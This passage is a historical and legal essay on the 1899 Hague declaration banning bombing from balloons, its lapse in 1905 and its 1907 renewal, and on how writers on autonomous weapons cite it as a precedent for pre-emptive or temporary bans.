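# The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from balloons as a precedent for temporary bans on AI weapons

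## What did the 1899 declaration ban, and why for only five years?

The balloon declaration, formally Hague Declaration IV,1 of 29 July 1899, was a treaty that banned dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Twenty-five states signed it. It took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905. Several of the leading air powers stayed out of the 1907 declaration that followed. Writers on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision) cite the 1899 declaration as an early pre-emptive ban, one adopted before the weapon is widely used in war. It was also a time-limited ban, which ends on a set date unless states renew it.

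### The conference and the Russian proposal

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia initiated the First Hague Peace Conference, which met from 18 May to 29 July 1899. Twenty-six states sent delegates. Most were European, and the others were the United States, Mexico, China, Japan, Persia and Siam. The Tsar chiefly wanted to halt the growth of armies, navies and military budgets, but the conference reached no agreement to do so. It made more progress on arbitration and the laws of war. Nobuo Hayashi (2017), in *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, notes that historians still dispute the Tsar's motives. Some think the rising cost of modern war worried him. Others point out that Russia lagged behind its European rivals and stood to gain if everyone stopped arming at once. Hayashi suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

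Balloons were a minor item on the Russian programme. The circular of 11 January 1899 (30 December 1898 in the Russian calendar) proposed a ban, with no time limit, on throwing projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by any similar means". The proposal went to the conference's First Commission, which dealt with armaments. A sub-commission, where military delegates did most of the talking, considered it first.

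The fullest account of what happened at the conference is M. W. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a legal history that follows the minutes in James Brown Scott's English edition. Royse argued that states give up only weapons they do not need, and he arranged his evidence to suit that argument. But he quoted the delegates at length, so readers can judge their words separately from his thesis.

### What a balloon could do in 1899

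Armies had used balloons mainly for observation. French balloon companies watched the Austrians from tethered balloons in the 1790s, the Union army telegraphed reports from the air in the American Civil War, and American forces used a tethered balloon at Santiago in 1898. Balloons could also carry people and cargo, but with little control over where they landed. During the siege of Paris in 1870–71, 64 free balloons carried 91 passengers and nearly a ton of dispatches out of the city, by Royse's figures, but none managed to fly back in.

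Bombing from balloons had a much poorer record. In 1849 Austria was besieging Venice, which had broken away the year before, and tried to end the siege by sending over explosives on paper balloons heated by straw fires. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) that the balloons did minor damage to Venice, and that some drifted back over the Austrian lines and blew up there while the Venetians cheered. Royse cites an Austrian veteran who remembered most of the roughly 200 balloons coming down in the sea. In both accounts, where the explosives landed depended on the wind. A Russian scheme to bomb Napoleon's army in 1812 had also failed, because the balloon was not ready for the battle of Borodino and its final version rose only 12 or 13 metres. Trials with aerial bombs in 1854 were unsuccessful,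 and Royse found no further bombing from balloons, or experiments with it, before the 1899 conference.

Free balloons, which drift with the wind, were nearly worthless as weapons. The military value of dirigibles, which have engines and steering, was less settled. Two French officers, Renard and Krebs, had flown an electric one in 1884. David Schwartz's aluminium airship made headway against a strong wind in 1897 before its motor stopped and it came down. By 1899 Alberto Santos-Dumont was flying small motor airships in Paris, and Count Zeppelin had begun building his first large one. Heavier-than-air machines were further off. The American scientist Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for about three-quarters of a mile in 1896, and a US Army board had given him $50,000 towards a version that could carry a man. Many of the civilian delegates at The Hague thought all this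 fanciful, but the soldiers seem to have been less sure.

### The text, clause by clause

The declaration fits on a page. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes it as *Declaration (IV,1)*. Its operative provisions follow.

The parties agree to prohibit "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons". The rule therefore restricts how balloons are used but does not ban balloons themselves. It applies to any target, so dropping a bomb on a column of soldiers is as much a breach as dropping one on a town.

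The ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". The Russian draft did not include the word "new". Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, wanted it understood that the phrase applied only to methods not yet invented and analogous to balloons, and the sub-commission added the word to rule out any other reading. The ban therefore covered no weapon already in service, but it did cover airships and aeroplanes that might appear later, at least on Royse's reading, which seems the natural one. Yet several delegates made it clear in the debates that they did not want to give up a practical airship. The wording would have covered one that arrived in 1903, so their freedom to use it depended on the ban's expiry date.

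The ban runs "for a term of five years", but the text does not specify a start date. The Dutch government, which kept the treaty, counted from 4 September 1900, when the first ratifications took effect, so the ban ended on 4 September 1905 for every party, however late it had joined. The declaration has no clause on renewal and does not require the parties to meet and review the question, so the ban would end unless they made a new agreement.

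The declaration applied only in wars between the contracting powers. It left each of them free to bomb from the air any state or people outside the treaty.

The declaration contained an all-participation clause, under which the ban no longer bound any belligerent once a state outside the treaty joined the war. Suppose that France and Germany, both parties, had gone to war in 1903. Neither could have bombed the other from balloons. If Britain, which was not a party, had then joined the French side, the ban would have stopped applying at once, even between France and Germany. Treaties on the laws of war commonly carried such a clause in this period. Hayashi connects it with the idea that the rules existed partly to keep the contest fair, since no army should have to fight under restraints that one of its enemies had never accepted. The clause made the ban fragile, because a belligerent could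 escape it by bringing in a single ally from outside the treaty.

States were to ratify the declaration as soon as possible and deposit their ratifications at The Hague. A state that had not signed could join later by writing to the Dutch government. Any party could withdraw by giving a year's notice, but the others would remain bound. A government could therefore have left well before the five years were up. The text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

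The declaration postponed one use of aircraft but did nothing to slow their development. States could still build, buy and improve balloons and train crews. They could use balloons in wartime to observe the enemy, direct troops or carry messages, the only jobs for which armies had found them useful. They could also design and test bombs and airships, and several states continued to fund aeronautical work.

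The conference adopted two other declarations, on asphyxiating gas and expanding bullets, and neither had an expiry date. Under the conference's Final Act, each declaration was a separate act, so a government could sign one without signing the others.

### How "forever" became five years

The sub-commission took up the proposal to ban bombing from balloons on 29 May. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands spoke in favour. He asked whether it was excessive to allow "infernal machines which seem to fall from the sky", and imagined gas-filled projectiles putting whole bodies of troops out of action. In a later report he added that such an attack resembled treachery, because nobody could guard against it. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia argued that armies already had enough ways to injure one another.

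The five-year term came up early, when Schwarzhoff asked whether the ban would be permanent or last for a fixed period, such as the five years already suggested for small arms. The figure seems to have come from the wider Russian programme, which also proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies. Royse does not report that anyone based it on a forecast of how quickly balloons would improve.

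The sub-commission nevertheless voted for a ban without a time limit. France, Britain and Romania voted against it because they preferred a temporary one. Captain William Crozier, an artillery officer and the American military delegate, turned their preference into the final text. He probably first moved his five-year amendment after this vote, and the chair ruled it out of order. Royse tells the story as though the amendment came before the vote, but in a speech on 7 June, which Royse quotes, Crozier listed the discharge of explosives from balloons among the things the sub-commission had already decided to prohibit. He was trying to reopen a closed question, which would explain the ruling.

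On 22 June he tried again in the full First Commission. General Mounier of France and General Sir John Ardagh of Britain supported him. Only Gilinsky objected, asking for at least ten years, but he gave way so that the vote could be unanimous. The full conference accepted the result without debate.

Crozier argued for a temporary ban because balloons in 1899 could not be steered accurately but might be in future. In the official report, which Richard quotes, Crozier said their bombs might therefore hit people who had no part in the fighting, which would bring the attacker no advantage. But he told the delegates that they were "without experience in the use of arms" that they proposed to prohibit for all time, and that someone might yet invent a practical way of using balloons. He thought a balloon that could be steered over a fortress would be useful and would also spare bystanders. Mounier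 concluded that better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war".

If inaccuracy is the only objection to bombing from balloons, a temporary ban follows fairly naturally. Den Beer Poortugael objected instead that troops cannot guard against an attack from above. Better balloons would leave those troops worse off, so his argument supported a permanent ban. Crozier's reasoning also has a gap, because a craft that can find a fortress can also find a city, and better steering protects civilians only if the commander wants to protect them.

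Reviewing the sub-commission's decisions on 7 June, Crozier said openly that wherever it had declined to restrict a weapon, it had meant to protect the weapon's efficacy, "even at the risk of increasing suffering". This is the best evidence for Royse's thesis. The first vote is evidence against it, because most of the sub-commission was ready to renounce bombing from the air permanently. Royse attributes that vote to civilian delegates who thought flight was unrealistic and small states that dreaded paying for another kind of armament. The second motive seems serious, since a small state that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want to prevent it.

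Royse also guessed at the motives behind the national positions. He thought American aeroplane experiments had probably prompted Crozier's amendment, and that Russia wanted to ban a weapon it had tried and failed to build. The Russian government had ordered a French airship in 1886 and then refused it as deficient, and Schwartz's first airship had failed disastrously at St Petersburg while its crew was inflating it. Both guesses are plausible, but the minutes mention no aeroplanes, and Gilinsky gave only humanitarian reasons.

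Later writers disagree about Crozier. A. Pearce Higgins, in his commentary on the Hague conferences, credited him with a "strenuous attempt" to make the declaration permanent, while Royse called the American delegation perhaps the most active opponent of permanence. Richard presents both statements without resolving the contradiction, but Royse's account fits the record better. Crozier asked twice for a five-year limit and got it the second time. Higgins's description fits Gilinsky much better. Higgins may still be partly right, because Royse names only three states as voting against the unlimited ban, and the United States is not one of them. The Americans may have let it pass before Crozier sought to shorten it.

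### Who signed, and who did not

The Netherlands was the depositary, the government that holds the treaty and records who has joined. Its list is in the Dutch Treaty Database under *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The list has 25 signatures, all dated 29 July 1899, and 23 of the signatories later ratified the declaration.

| Ratified | States |
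|---|---|
| 4 September 1900 | Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Persia, Portugal, Romania, Russia, Siam, Spain, Sweden and Norway |
| October–December 1900 | Japan, Montenegro, Switzerland |
| April–July 1901 | Greece, Mexico, Serbia, Luxembourg |
| 21 November 1904 | China |
| Signed, no ratification listed | Ottoman Empire, United States |

The declaration expired on the same date for every party, so China's promise lasted less than ten months. The Dutch list may be incomplete for the United States, which printed the declaration in its Statutes at Large next to the conference's three conventions. This suggests that the American government considered itself a party.

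Britain was the only one of the 26 states at the conference that did not sign, although Ardagh had backed the five-year limit in the commission. Every other great power in Europe ratified, but under the all-participation clause, Britain's entry into any war among them would have released them all from the ban. The British public had little chance to follow the negotiations. When the Irish member John Dillon asked in the House of Commons on 5 June what line the British delegate had taken on dropping explosives from balloons, Arthur Balfour replied that the delegates had agreed to keep their proceedings secret (Hansard, *HC Deb 05 June 1899*).

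## Why did the leading air powers let the ban lapse, and was it ever broken?

The balloon declaration expired on 4 September 1905, and no conference met in time to renew it. The Second Hague Peace Conference opened on 15 June 1907, and the declaration it produced took effect only in November 1909. For more than four years, no treaty dealt specifically with bombing from the air. Royse gives the year of expiry as 1904, but the Dutch Treaty Database confirms 1905.

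### Airships by 1907

By 1907 France and Germany had airships that could fly out, turn round and come home.

France was ahead in airships. According to *Aerial Bombardment*, one built by the Lebaudy company covered stretches of 60 miles at nearly 25 miles an hour in 1902–03. The next Lebaudy flew 130 miles with officers aboard. A bad landing nearly wrecked it, but the French army took it over. Royse thought French trials in 1905 had shown that bombing from airships was practicable. The *Patrie*, which followed in 1906, reached 28 miles an hour and 3,000 feet, and the government was proud enough of it to send the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, up for a ride.

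Germany was catching up quickly. In 1906 Count Zeppelin's third airship carried 11 people 67 miles in a little over two hours, and in 1907 it stayed up for more than eight hours. German officers were also developing two smaller types for use with troops in the field, and there were rumours of secret bombing trials near Metz. Royse estimated that the best airships of 1907 could hit a target at least 150 miles away.

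Aeroplanes mattered much less. The longest flight in Europe by October 1907 was under a mile. But France was experimenting with several machines and had reportedly offered the Wright brothers a large sum for one that met its requirements. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, broke off talks with the Wrights in January 1907. Britain's one small airship was a failure, and the United States had no airships.

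### The vote on renewal

Russia called the 1907 conference, as it had the first, but this time it kept arms limitation off the programme. At least four European governments had already announced that they would not discuss the subject there. The programme did include renewing the balloon declaration. Higgins's 1909 commentary, *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, follows the debate vote by vote.

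Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years on the same terms. Its delegate said renewal would answer the sceptics who thought states had accepted the ban in 1899 only because balloons were no use for bombing. Lord Reay, for Britain, asked whether land and sea were not enough for nations to fight over without adding the air. He also argued that states were already struggling with the cost of armies and navies, and could still prevent a third arms race if they acted before it started.

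Louis Renault, the French delegate, replied that the method of delivery was irrelevant. Bombarding a hospital was unlawful and destroying an arsenal was lawful, whether the shell came from a cannon or a balloon. He said aerial navigation was advancing fast, and he was unwilling to give up discoveries that did not make war less humane. In effect, he was saying that the accurate airship Crozier had hoped for in 1899 had arrived or nearly arrived.

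On 7 August a sub-commission backed the Belgian proposal by 28 votes to 6, with ten states absent. France, Russia, Spain, Argentina, Montenegro and Persia voted against. Germany and Romania voted in favour on condition that everyone else did. The German jurist Christian Meurer, whom Royse cites, thought the German condition was a polite refusal. That seems likely, but Germany's commitment was never tested because France opposed the proposal.

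Twenty-seven of the 44 states at the conference eventually signed the 1907 declaration. The 17 that did not included France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan. Among the great powers, Britain, the United States and Austria-Hungary signed, but Austria-Hungary never ratified. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*, shows that only 15 of the 27 signatories ratified it.

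Royse attributed these positions to each state's air strength, and he was largely right about the strongest states. France had voted for a temporary ban in 1899, when it had little to lose, and opposed renewal once it had the best airships in the world. Russia had wanted a permanent ban in 1899 but voted against even a temporary one in 1907. Royse counted only France and Germany as real air powers by then, though Richard's Lieber Institute article adds that Russia's programme was growing rapidly. Britain had refused to sign in 1899 but supported renewal in 1907, when it had almost no aircraft and an airship could fly over the navy that protected it.

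Air strength explains the smaller states' choices less well. Most supported renewal, which fits their fear of paying for another kind of weapon. One French delegate, Baron d'Estournelles de Constant, argued that cheap aircraft would help small countries defend themselves, but few of them seem to have agreed. Guatemala and Paraguay stayed out of the renewed declaration even though they had no air fleets to protect. Argentina and Persia voted against renewal in August but signed in October. Some of these governments may have been following larger friendly states or not have cared much about the issue.

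### An end date that never came

Belgium had proposed a five-year ban. On 17 August Sir Edward Fry, the chief British delegate, moved to make the ban last until the end of the next peace conference instead. The full conference passed his version by 28 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, and then passed the five-year version by 29 to 8, with 7 abstentions. Higgins noticed that the official report did not explain why Fry's version ended up in the treaty, although it had received one vote fewer.

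The final text applies "for a period extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference", in the English translation in the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). It otherwise closely follows the 1899 declaration, and keeps the all-participation clause and the year's notice for withdrawal.

Fry's wording improved on the 1899 ban, which had run out almost two years before states met to discuss it. A ban tied to the next conference could not expire before the parties had a chance to renew it. But this relied on the conference taking place. The delegates expected it in about eight years, but the First World War intervened and it has never been held. The ban therefore became permanent by accident, at least for the states that had joined.

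### The French alternative: Article 25

The opponents of renewal still wanted some rules for air warfare. Russia proposed replacing the temporary ban on all bombing from balloons with a permanent ban on bombing undefended towns, villages and buildings. Italy proposed allowing bombing only from steerable balloons with military crews, and applying the existing limits on land and naval bombardment to bombing from the air.

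The first Italian rule addressed Crozier's earlier worry about accuracy. The German delegate objected that steering a balloon and dropping things from it were separate matters. The sub-commission passed both rules, the first by 21 votes to 8 and the second by 31 to 1, but neither survived as a separate provision.

France proposed a simpler solution. Article 25 of the regulations on land warfare already prohibited attacking or bombarding undefended towns, and France suggested adding the words "by any means whatsoever" so that it would cover aircraft as well as guns. The conference agreed. This rule had no expiry date and did not depend on the balloon declaration, so it also applied to states that refused to sign the declaration. France gave up no useful weapon, and Russia got most of what it had asked for.

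The weakness was the word "undefended", which the conference did not define. Higgins complained that the 17 states outside the declaration kept the right to bomb any place that did not meet "that undefined description". The test makes some sense for an army, which can march into a town that nobody is defending and so has no need to shell it. It makes less sense for an airship, which cannot occupy a town, and a city a hundred miles behind the front is not open to the enemy merely because it has no garrison.

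Such a city might contain an arsenal and half a million people. If it counted as undefended, Article 25 protected the arsenal along with the houses, although Renault had just told the conference that destroying an arsenal from the air was lawful. If a few guns on the outskirts made the city defended, the article protected neither. Other articles still required commanders to give warning in most cases and to spare hospitals and churches as far as possible, but no general rule separated the arsenal from the streets around it. Governments also had good reason to put guns around their cities, and doing so could forfeit the article's protection.

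Article 25 was therefore no substitute for the balloon declaration, which had protected soldiers in the field as well as towns.

### Testing the claim that states broke the ban

Aircraft bombed cities within a few years of the 1907 conference, but this broke the ban only if it bound the states responsible at the time. A **breach** occurs when a state does what a treaty forbids while the treaty binds it. A ban can also fail by **lapse**, when it reaches its end date without renewal, or by **non-participation**, when the states that matter never join. The all-participation clause made non-participation more damaging.

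The table applies this test to the cases that matter most.

| Case | Was a declaration in force? | Did it bind both sides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | Yes, the 1899 declaration | Yes | No bombing from balloons |
| Italian bombing in Libya, 1911 | Only the 1907 declaration | No. Italy never signed and the Ottoman Empire never ratified | Non-participation |
| German airship attack on Liège, August 1914 | Only the 1907 declaration | No. Belgium had ratified but Germany never signed | Non-participation |
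| Second World War | Only the 1907 declaration | No. The Axis powers, France and the Soviet Union were outside it | Non-participation |
| India–Pakistan war, 1965 | Only the 1907 declaration | Yes, on paper | Breach only if the declaration covers aeroplanes |

The Russo-Japanese War is the best test of the 1899 declaration. Russia and Japan had both ratified it in 1900. The war began in February 1904, and they signed the peace treaty on 5 September 1905, one day after the ban expired. Neither side dropped anything from a balloon during the war.

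This was not much of a sacrifice. Russia sent balloon companies to the front with heavy equipment that got stuck on bad roads, and one company set out for Port Arthur but found the city already under siege. The Japanese put up a tethered balloon during that siege but kept it too far back to be of much use. In Royse's account, both armies used balloons only for observation and made no free flights. The enemy would almost certainly have captured any free balloon sent over its lines.

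Britain was not a party to the declaration, so it could have bombed the Boers from the air in the war that began in 1899 without breaking the ban. The British army built up four balloon sections for the campaign but, like the Russian and Japanese armies, used them only to observe the enemy and direct artillery. Since Britain behaved this way without any obligation, Russian and Japanese compliance is weak evidence that the declaration restrained anyone.

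In November 1911, an Italian airman attacked Ottoman forces in Libya in the first wartime bombing from an aeroplane. The 1899 declaration had lapsed six years earlier. Even if states had renewed it on the same terms, it would not have applied, because the Dutch list shows no Ottoman ratification of the 1899 declaration either.

A German Zeppelin attacked Liège on 6 August 1914, two days after Germany invaded Belgium. Belgium had ratified the 1907 declaration in August 1910, but Germany had not joined it and so was not bound by it. Article 25 gave the city little protection because it was defended by a ring of forts and the German army was fighting to take it. By the end of the war, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Much of this bombing raised serious questions under other rules of war, but it did not breach the balloon declarations.

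Joining the 1907 declaration did not protect a state from countries that had not joined. Ethiopia joined on 2 August 1935. Two months later Italy, which had never joined, invaded Ethiopia and bombed it from the air.

Because non-parties fought in the Second World War, the all-participation clause released Britain, the United States and China as well. The US Army's 1940 field manual, which Richard quotes, had already called the declaration "of comparatively slight value" because Britain and the United States were the only great powers to have ratified it. The manual added that the declaration did not restrict modern aircraft attacking armed forces or defended places. In May 1942 the War Department announced in Circular 136 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

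The first half of the sentence was legally correct, and a state does not breach a rule that does not bind it, so this was not an admission of breach, although it can look like one. The circular was not a proper withdrawal either. Denouncing the declaration requires written notice to the Dutch government, and the Treaty Database records no American renunciation, although a 1943 Army textbook said that the United States had "expressly denounced" it.

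Britain and Japan also used balloons, the weapon the declaration named, during the war. Britain's Operation Outward released surplus weather balloons trailing wires to short-circuit German power lines, and more than half carried incendiaries. Free balloons were still not much more accurate than in 1899. Some of the British ones drifted to Sweden and Switzerland, and one knocked out the electricity in Ipswich. From November 1944 Japan launched about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs at North America. Most never arrived, but one killed a pregnant woman and five Sunday school pupils in Oregon.

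The India–Pakistan war of 1965 is a stronger candidate for a breach. The Dutch list shows both countries as parties by succession, meaning that they took over obligations that had applied before independence, although Richard writes that the conflicts since 1907 have involved states outside the declaration. India and Pakistan fought each other that September without a third belligerent, and each bombed the other's airfields. If aeroplanes count as "other new methods of a similar nature", both countries were in breach.

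That condition is doubtful. Royse's reading of the same words in 1899 would include aeroplanes, which hardly existed then. By 1965 aeroplanes were no longer new, and states had treated the declaration as irrelevant to them for half a century. It would be a stretch to say that the ban was finally broken in 1965. But the claim that nobody ever breached the 1907 declaration depends on a narrow reading, under which it bans bombing from little more than balloons and airships.

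The ban therefore failed mainly because it lapsed in 1905 and some powers stayed out of it after 1907. France and Germany had declined to renew their promise, so they could bomb from airships without breaking it.

### Later rules on bombing

After the First World War, lawyers tried to make the legality of bombing depend on the target rather than on whether the town was defended. A commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, to destroy private property without military character or to injure non-combatants. Another article allowed bombing only against listed military objectives, which was similar to Renault's distinction between the hospital and the arsenal. No government turned the draft into a binding treaty. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but that failed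 too.

Binding treaty rules of this kind came only in 1977, with Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, even in an area that also contains military targets, and requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Unlike the balloon declaration, it does not forbid any particular way of delivering a bomb. Writers on autonomous weapons have discussed whether the earlier failures helped lead to it.

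### A treaty still in force

The 1907 declaration has never formally ended. A 1988 note by the legal scholars D. Schindler and J. Toman, in the entry *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907) on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, describes it as "still formally in force". Britain, the United States and China remain on the Dutch list.

This was long a curiosity, but Richard argued in April 2026 that it had become a practical problem because Ukraine had made attack balloons useful. Ukraine has sent balloons carrying bombs and attack drones into Russia, and in 2025 it used them against oil refineries and targets in Moscow and Ryazan. The balloons cannot steer, but they appear to carry satellite positioning equipment that could release a weapon at a chosen point. They are cheap, fly very high and can travel hundreds of miles or more. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party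 to the declaration, so it does not restrict them.

A war between the United States and China would be different if no outside state joined in. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual puts the declaration among documents of "mainly historical value", but Richard points out that disuse alone does not end a treaty. China's position is uncertain because the People's Republic decides case by case whether to honour treaties from before 1949, and it might regard this one as an unequal bargain struck when China was weak. If China is not bound, neither is the United States in a war against it. China could also leave the question open and accuse the United States of lawbreaking if American forces used balloons.

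Richard recommends that the United States give formal notice and withdraw. He thinks the declaration has almost no practical value and that withdrawal would let American forces use the new balloons without legal doubt. His legal point is sound, but the danger seems small because the all-participation clause would end the obligation as soon as a non-party such as Japan entered the war, and a war between the United States and China could easily draw Japan in. Withdrawal would take a year to take effect, so a government that waited for the war to start would probably be too late.

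## How do writers on autonomous weapons use the declaration?

Writers on autonomous weapons mostly cite the balloon declaration as evidence about whether states can control a weapon before learning how useful it is in war. There are few historical cases to draw on. The declaration had a five-year term, but none of the writers below proposes a five-year ban on autonomous weapons, and the one who praises the time limit most is arguing against bans.

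### Scharre on the record of weapons bans

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, wrote *Army of None* (2018) about autonomous weapons and the campaign to ban them. One chapter covers the "mixed history of arms control" and takes its title from the medieval Church's failed ban on the crossbow. The next chapter sets out four options for autonomous weapons, none with an expiry date: a full ban, a ban on those that target people, "rules of the road" for using them, and a general principle that humans must exercise judgment in war.

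Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, mention the five-year term in passing and trace the ban to uncertainty about "this new vehicle, the hot air balloon". In their account, states feared a weapon that could cross the battle lines and bombard undefended cities indiscriminately. They contrast this with the same conference's bans on gas and expanding bullets, which dealt with the suffering of victims, whereas a bomb dropped from a balloon causes no more suffering than a cannon shell.

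This is about half right. The delegates were unsure about the steerable airship, but armies had been using balloons for a century. Den Beer Poortugael also worried about troops in the field as well as bystanders.

The paper also reprints Scharre's table of more than 40 attempts at arms control. He classes the balloon bans of 1899 and 1907 together as "short lived" and gives their purpose as reducing civilian casualties. He lists the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities separately, as "failed". Separating the two makes sense, but "short lived" is a slightly odd label for the 1899 ban, which nobody abandoned before its five-year term ended, and odder for the 1907 declaration, which is still formally in force. Scharre gives the same label to Henry VIII's limits on gun ownership, which the king did abandon when he went to war with France.

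Scharre and Lamberth make a clearer mistake about the First World War when they write that Germany sent a Zeppelin against Liège "despite the 1899 and 1907 Hague prohibitions". Neither declaration bound Germany in 1914. The mistake affects the lesson for AI. If Germany had broken a promise, that would suggest a ban needs better enforcement, but its refusal to make one points to the difficulty of getting the main powers to join.

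### The test of desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful if it restrains what states actually do. They think its chances depend on desirability and feasibility.

Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to the political or military order. A state must also weigh its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to enemies. Scharre and Lamberth think military value counts most.

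For Scharre and Lamberth, feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it in wartime, whether they can tell if others are obeying it, and how many states have to take part. They do not assess the balloon declaration factor by factor, but their test is easy to apply to it.

| Factor | In 1899 | In 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, because free balloons could not hit a target | High for France and Germany, which had usable airships |
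| Horribleness | Bombs might fall on bystanders | Much the same, though France thought a bomb no worse than a shell |
| Clarity | High, because the rule allowed no bombing from balloons at all | High |
| Ability to comply | High, because armies used balloons only for observation and transport | High, because airships could still scout |
| Verification | Easy, because an enemy would notice the bombs | Easy |
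| States needed | Few, though nobody knew who would build good airships | Mainly France and Germany |

The feasibility of a ban barely changed between the two conferences. The weapons' military value rose, and that was enough to keep France and Germany from renewing the declaration, much as Scharre and Lamberth would predict.

The declaration fits less well with Scharre and Lamberth's explanation of why states failed to restrain bombing, which compares bombing with poison gas in the Second World War. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other, and for the first year they also tried to avoid deliberate attacks on each other's civilians. Scharre and Lamberth borrow the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies can cooperate most easily around simple and conspicuous limits, such as "no gas". The rules on bombing allowed some targets and forbade others, so a navigation error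 could look like a decision to escalate. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint on both sides ended.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that controls on aircraft might have succeeded if states had tried to ban them as weapons entirely. But the balloon declaration came close to such a ban. It let states own airships but not bomb anything from them, and France rejected it in 1907 because it wanted to be able to bomb lawful targets such as arsenals. A simple rule may be easier to keep once states have accepted it, but its simplicity doesn't give a state with a valuable weapon a reason to accept it.

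A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than the ban on bombing from balloons. Anyone under an airship could tell that it was dropping bombs, but a missile that chooses its own targets may look the same as one that does not. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could also update the software after inspectors had left. They suggest, among other options, banning something visible instead, such as all small armed drones, autonomous or not.

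Some writers on autonomous weapons warn against basing a pre-emptive ban on technical details, because states are bad at predicting how a technology will develop. They prefer rules about what a weapon is intended to do. The Hague delegates named balloons and added "other new methods of a similar nature", which helped the ban cover airships but left room for argument about later aircraft.

Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to hold more talks that include engineers, track AI progress and use export controls carefully. They also want policymakers to be ready to shift their attention as the technology changes. They do not argue for temporary bans, though someone could use that advice to do so.

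### Which weapons resist bans

A weapon's own characteristics also affect whether states will restrict it. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, picked out six from the historical record:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the weapon reaches targets that others cannot, or can win a war.
- **Novelty:** whether it is new or descends from familiar weapons.
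- **Deployment:** how far armed forces have already built it into their operations.
- **Medical compatibility:** whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes.
- **Disruptiveness:** whether it threatens the existing military or social order.
- **Notoriety:** how strongly the public dislikes it.

Watts, an American law professor, calls the 1899 declaration "exceptionally short-lived and ineffective". He thinks states are especially reluctant to restrict means of delivery, such as aircraft and submarines, because these let them reach enemies who were previously out of range. He expects new delivery systems to be just as hard to regulate. These seem to include armed drones that can search for targets beyond the range of an operator's signal.

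Even in 1899, Watts's criteria would have given a mixed forecast for a ban on bombing from balloons. The weapon did not work and no army had deployed it for bombing, which favoured a ban. But the criteria also suggested that states would resist one, because a bomb causes blast and fragment wounds of a kind that army surgeons already treated, and a good airship would upset the balance of power. Watts found that states had accepted early limits on some new weapons, including gas, and rejected them for others, including submarines, so novelty alone does not show whether states will accept a ban.

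Watts considers a weapon's disruptiveness a sign that regulation will fail, because powerful states keep trying to suppress disruptive weapons and rarely succeed. Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness as part of a weapon's horribleness, and so as a reason to want a ban. The 1907 vote supports both views. The prospect of airships flying over its navy made Britain want the ban and gave its rivals a reason to refuse.

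Scharre and Lamberth summarise eight factors that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof identified as affecting whether a weapons ban succeeds. Crootof thinks a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if an earlier treaty covers similar ground, and if the public supports it, though she thinks public opinion is far from decisive. The last factor is how many states join and which ones they are. If most of the world ratifies a ban but the states that make or use the weapon do not, she finds it hard to call the ban a success. The 1907 declaration, which France and Germany did not join, is close to this case.

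Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities can outweigh a weapon's characteristics. He also allows that limits on a weapon's use may succeed where a ban would fail. States would not give up bombing from the air, for example, but they eventually accepted rules on what they could bomb.

### The declaration as a pause for study

Jensen, another American law professor, comes closest to praising the time limit. In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (2015), he calls the 1899 declaration a "temporary moratorium" and a "legal pause". He says the delegates knew too little about balloons to justify a complete ban, so they gave themselves time to find out whether armies could use them lawfully.

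Yet Jensen cites the episode as a reason not to ban new weapons early. He thinks the existing law of armed conflict (the "LOAC" of his title) already gives governments guidance on what they may build. If the law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, a government that wants to use robots in war has a reason to develop robots that can too. Parties to Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also have a duty, under Article 36, to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. Jensen accepts that there may be moral or policy reasons to ban autonomous weapons, but he denies that the law of armed conflict provides a good one.

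The declaration did not provide for a study or a review, so he describes the pause too generously when he says the delegates scheduled the subject for the next Hague conference.

Jensen also concludes that the early warnings of catastrophe from new weapons were "ill-founded", which is hard to accept in the case of aircraft. Scharre and Lamberth report that German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. Bombing in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Jensen notes that states never adopted the air warfare rules of 1923, so air forces had only customary law to guide them. If that law sent a signal, the governments that bombed cities did not heed it. He can fairly reply that the law eventually caught up, but that does little to reassure anyone worried about the first decades of a new weapon.

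### Can a failed ban help later law?

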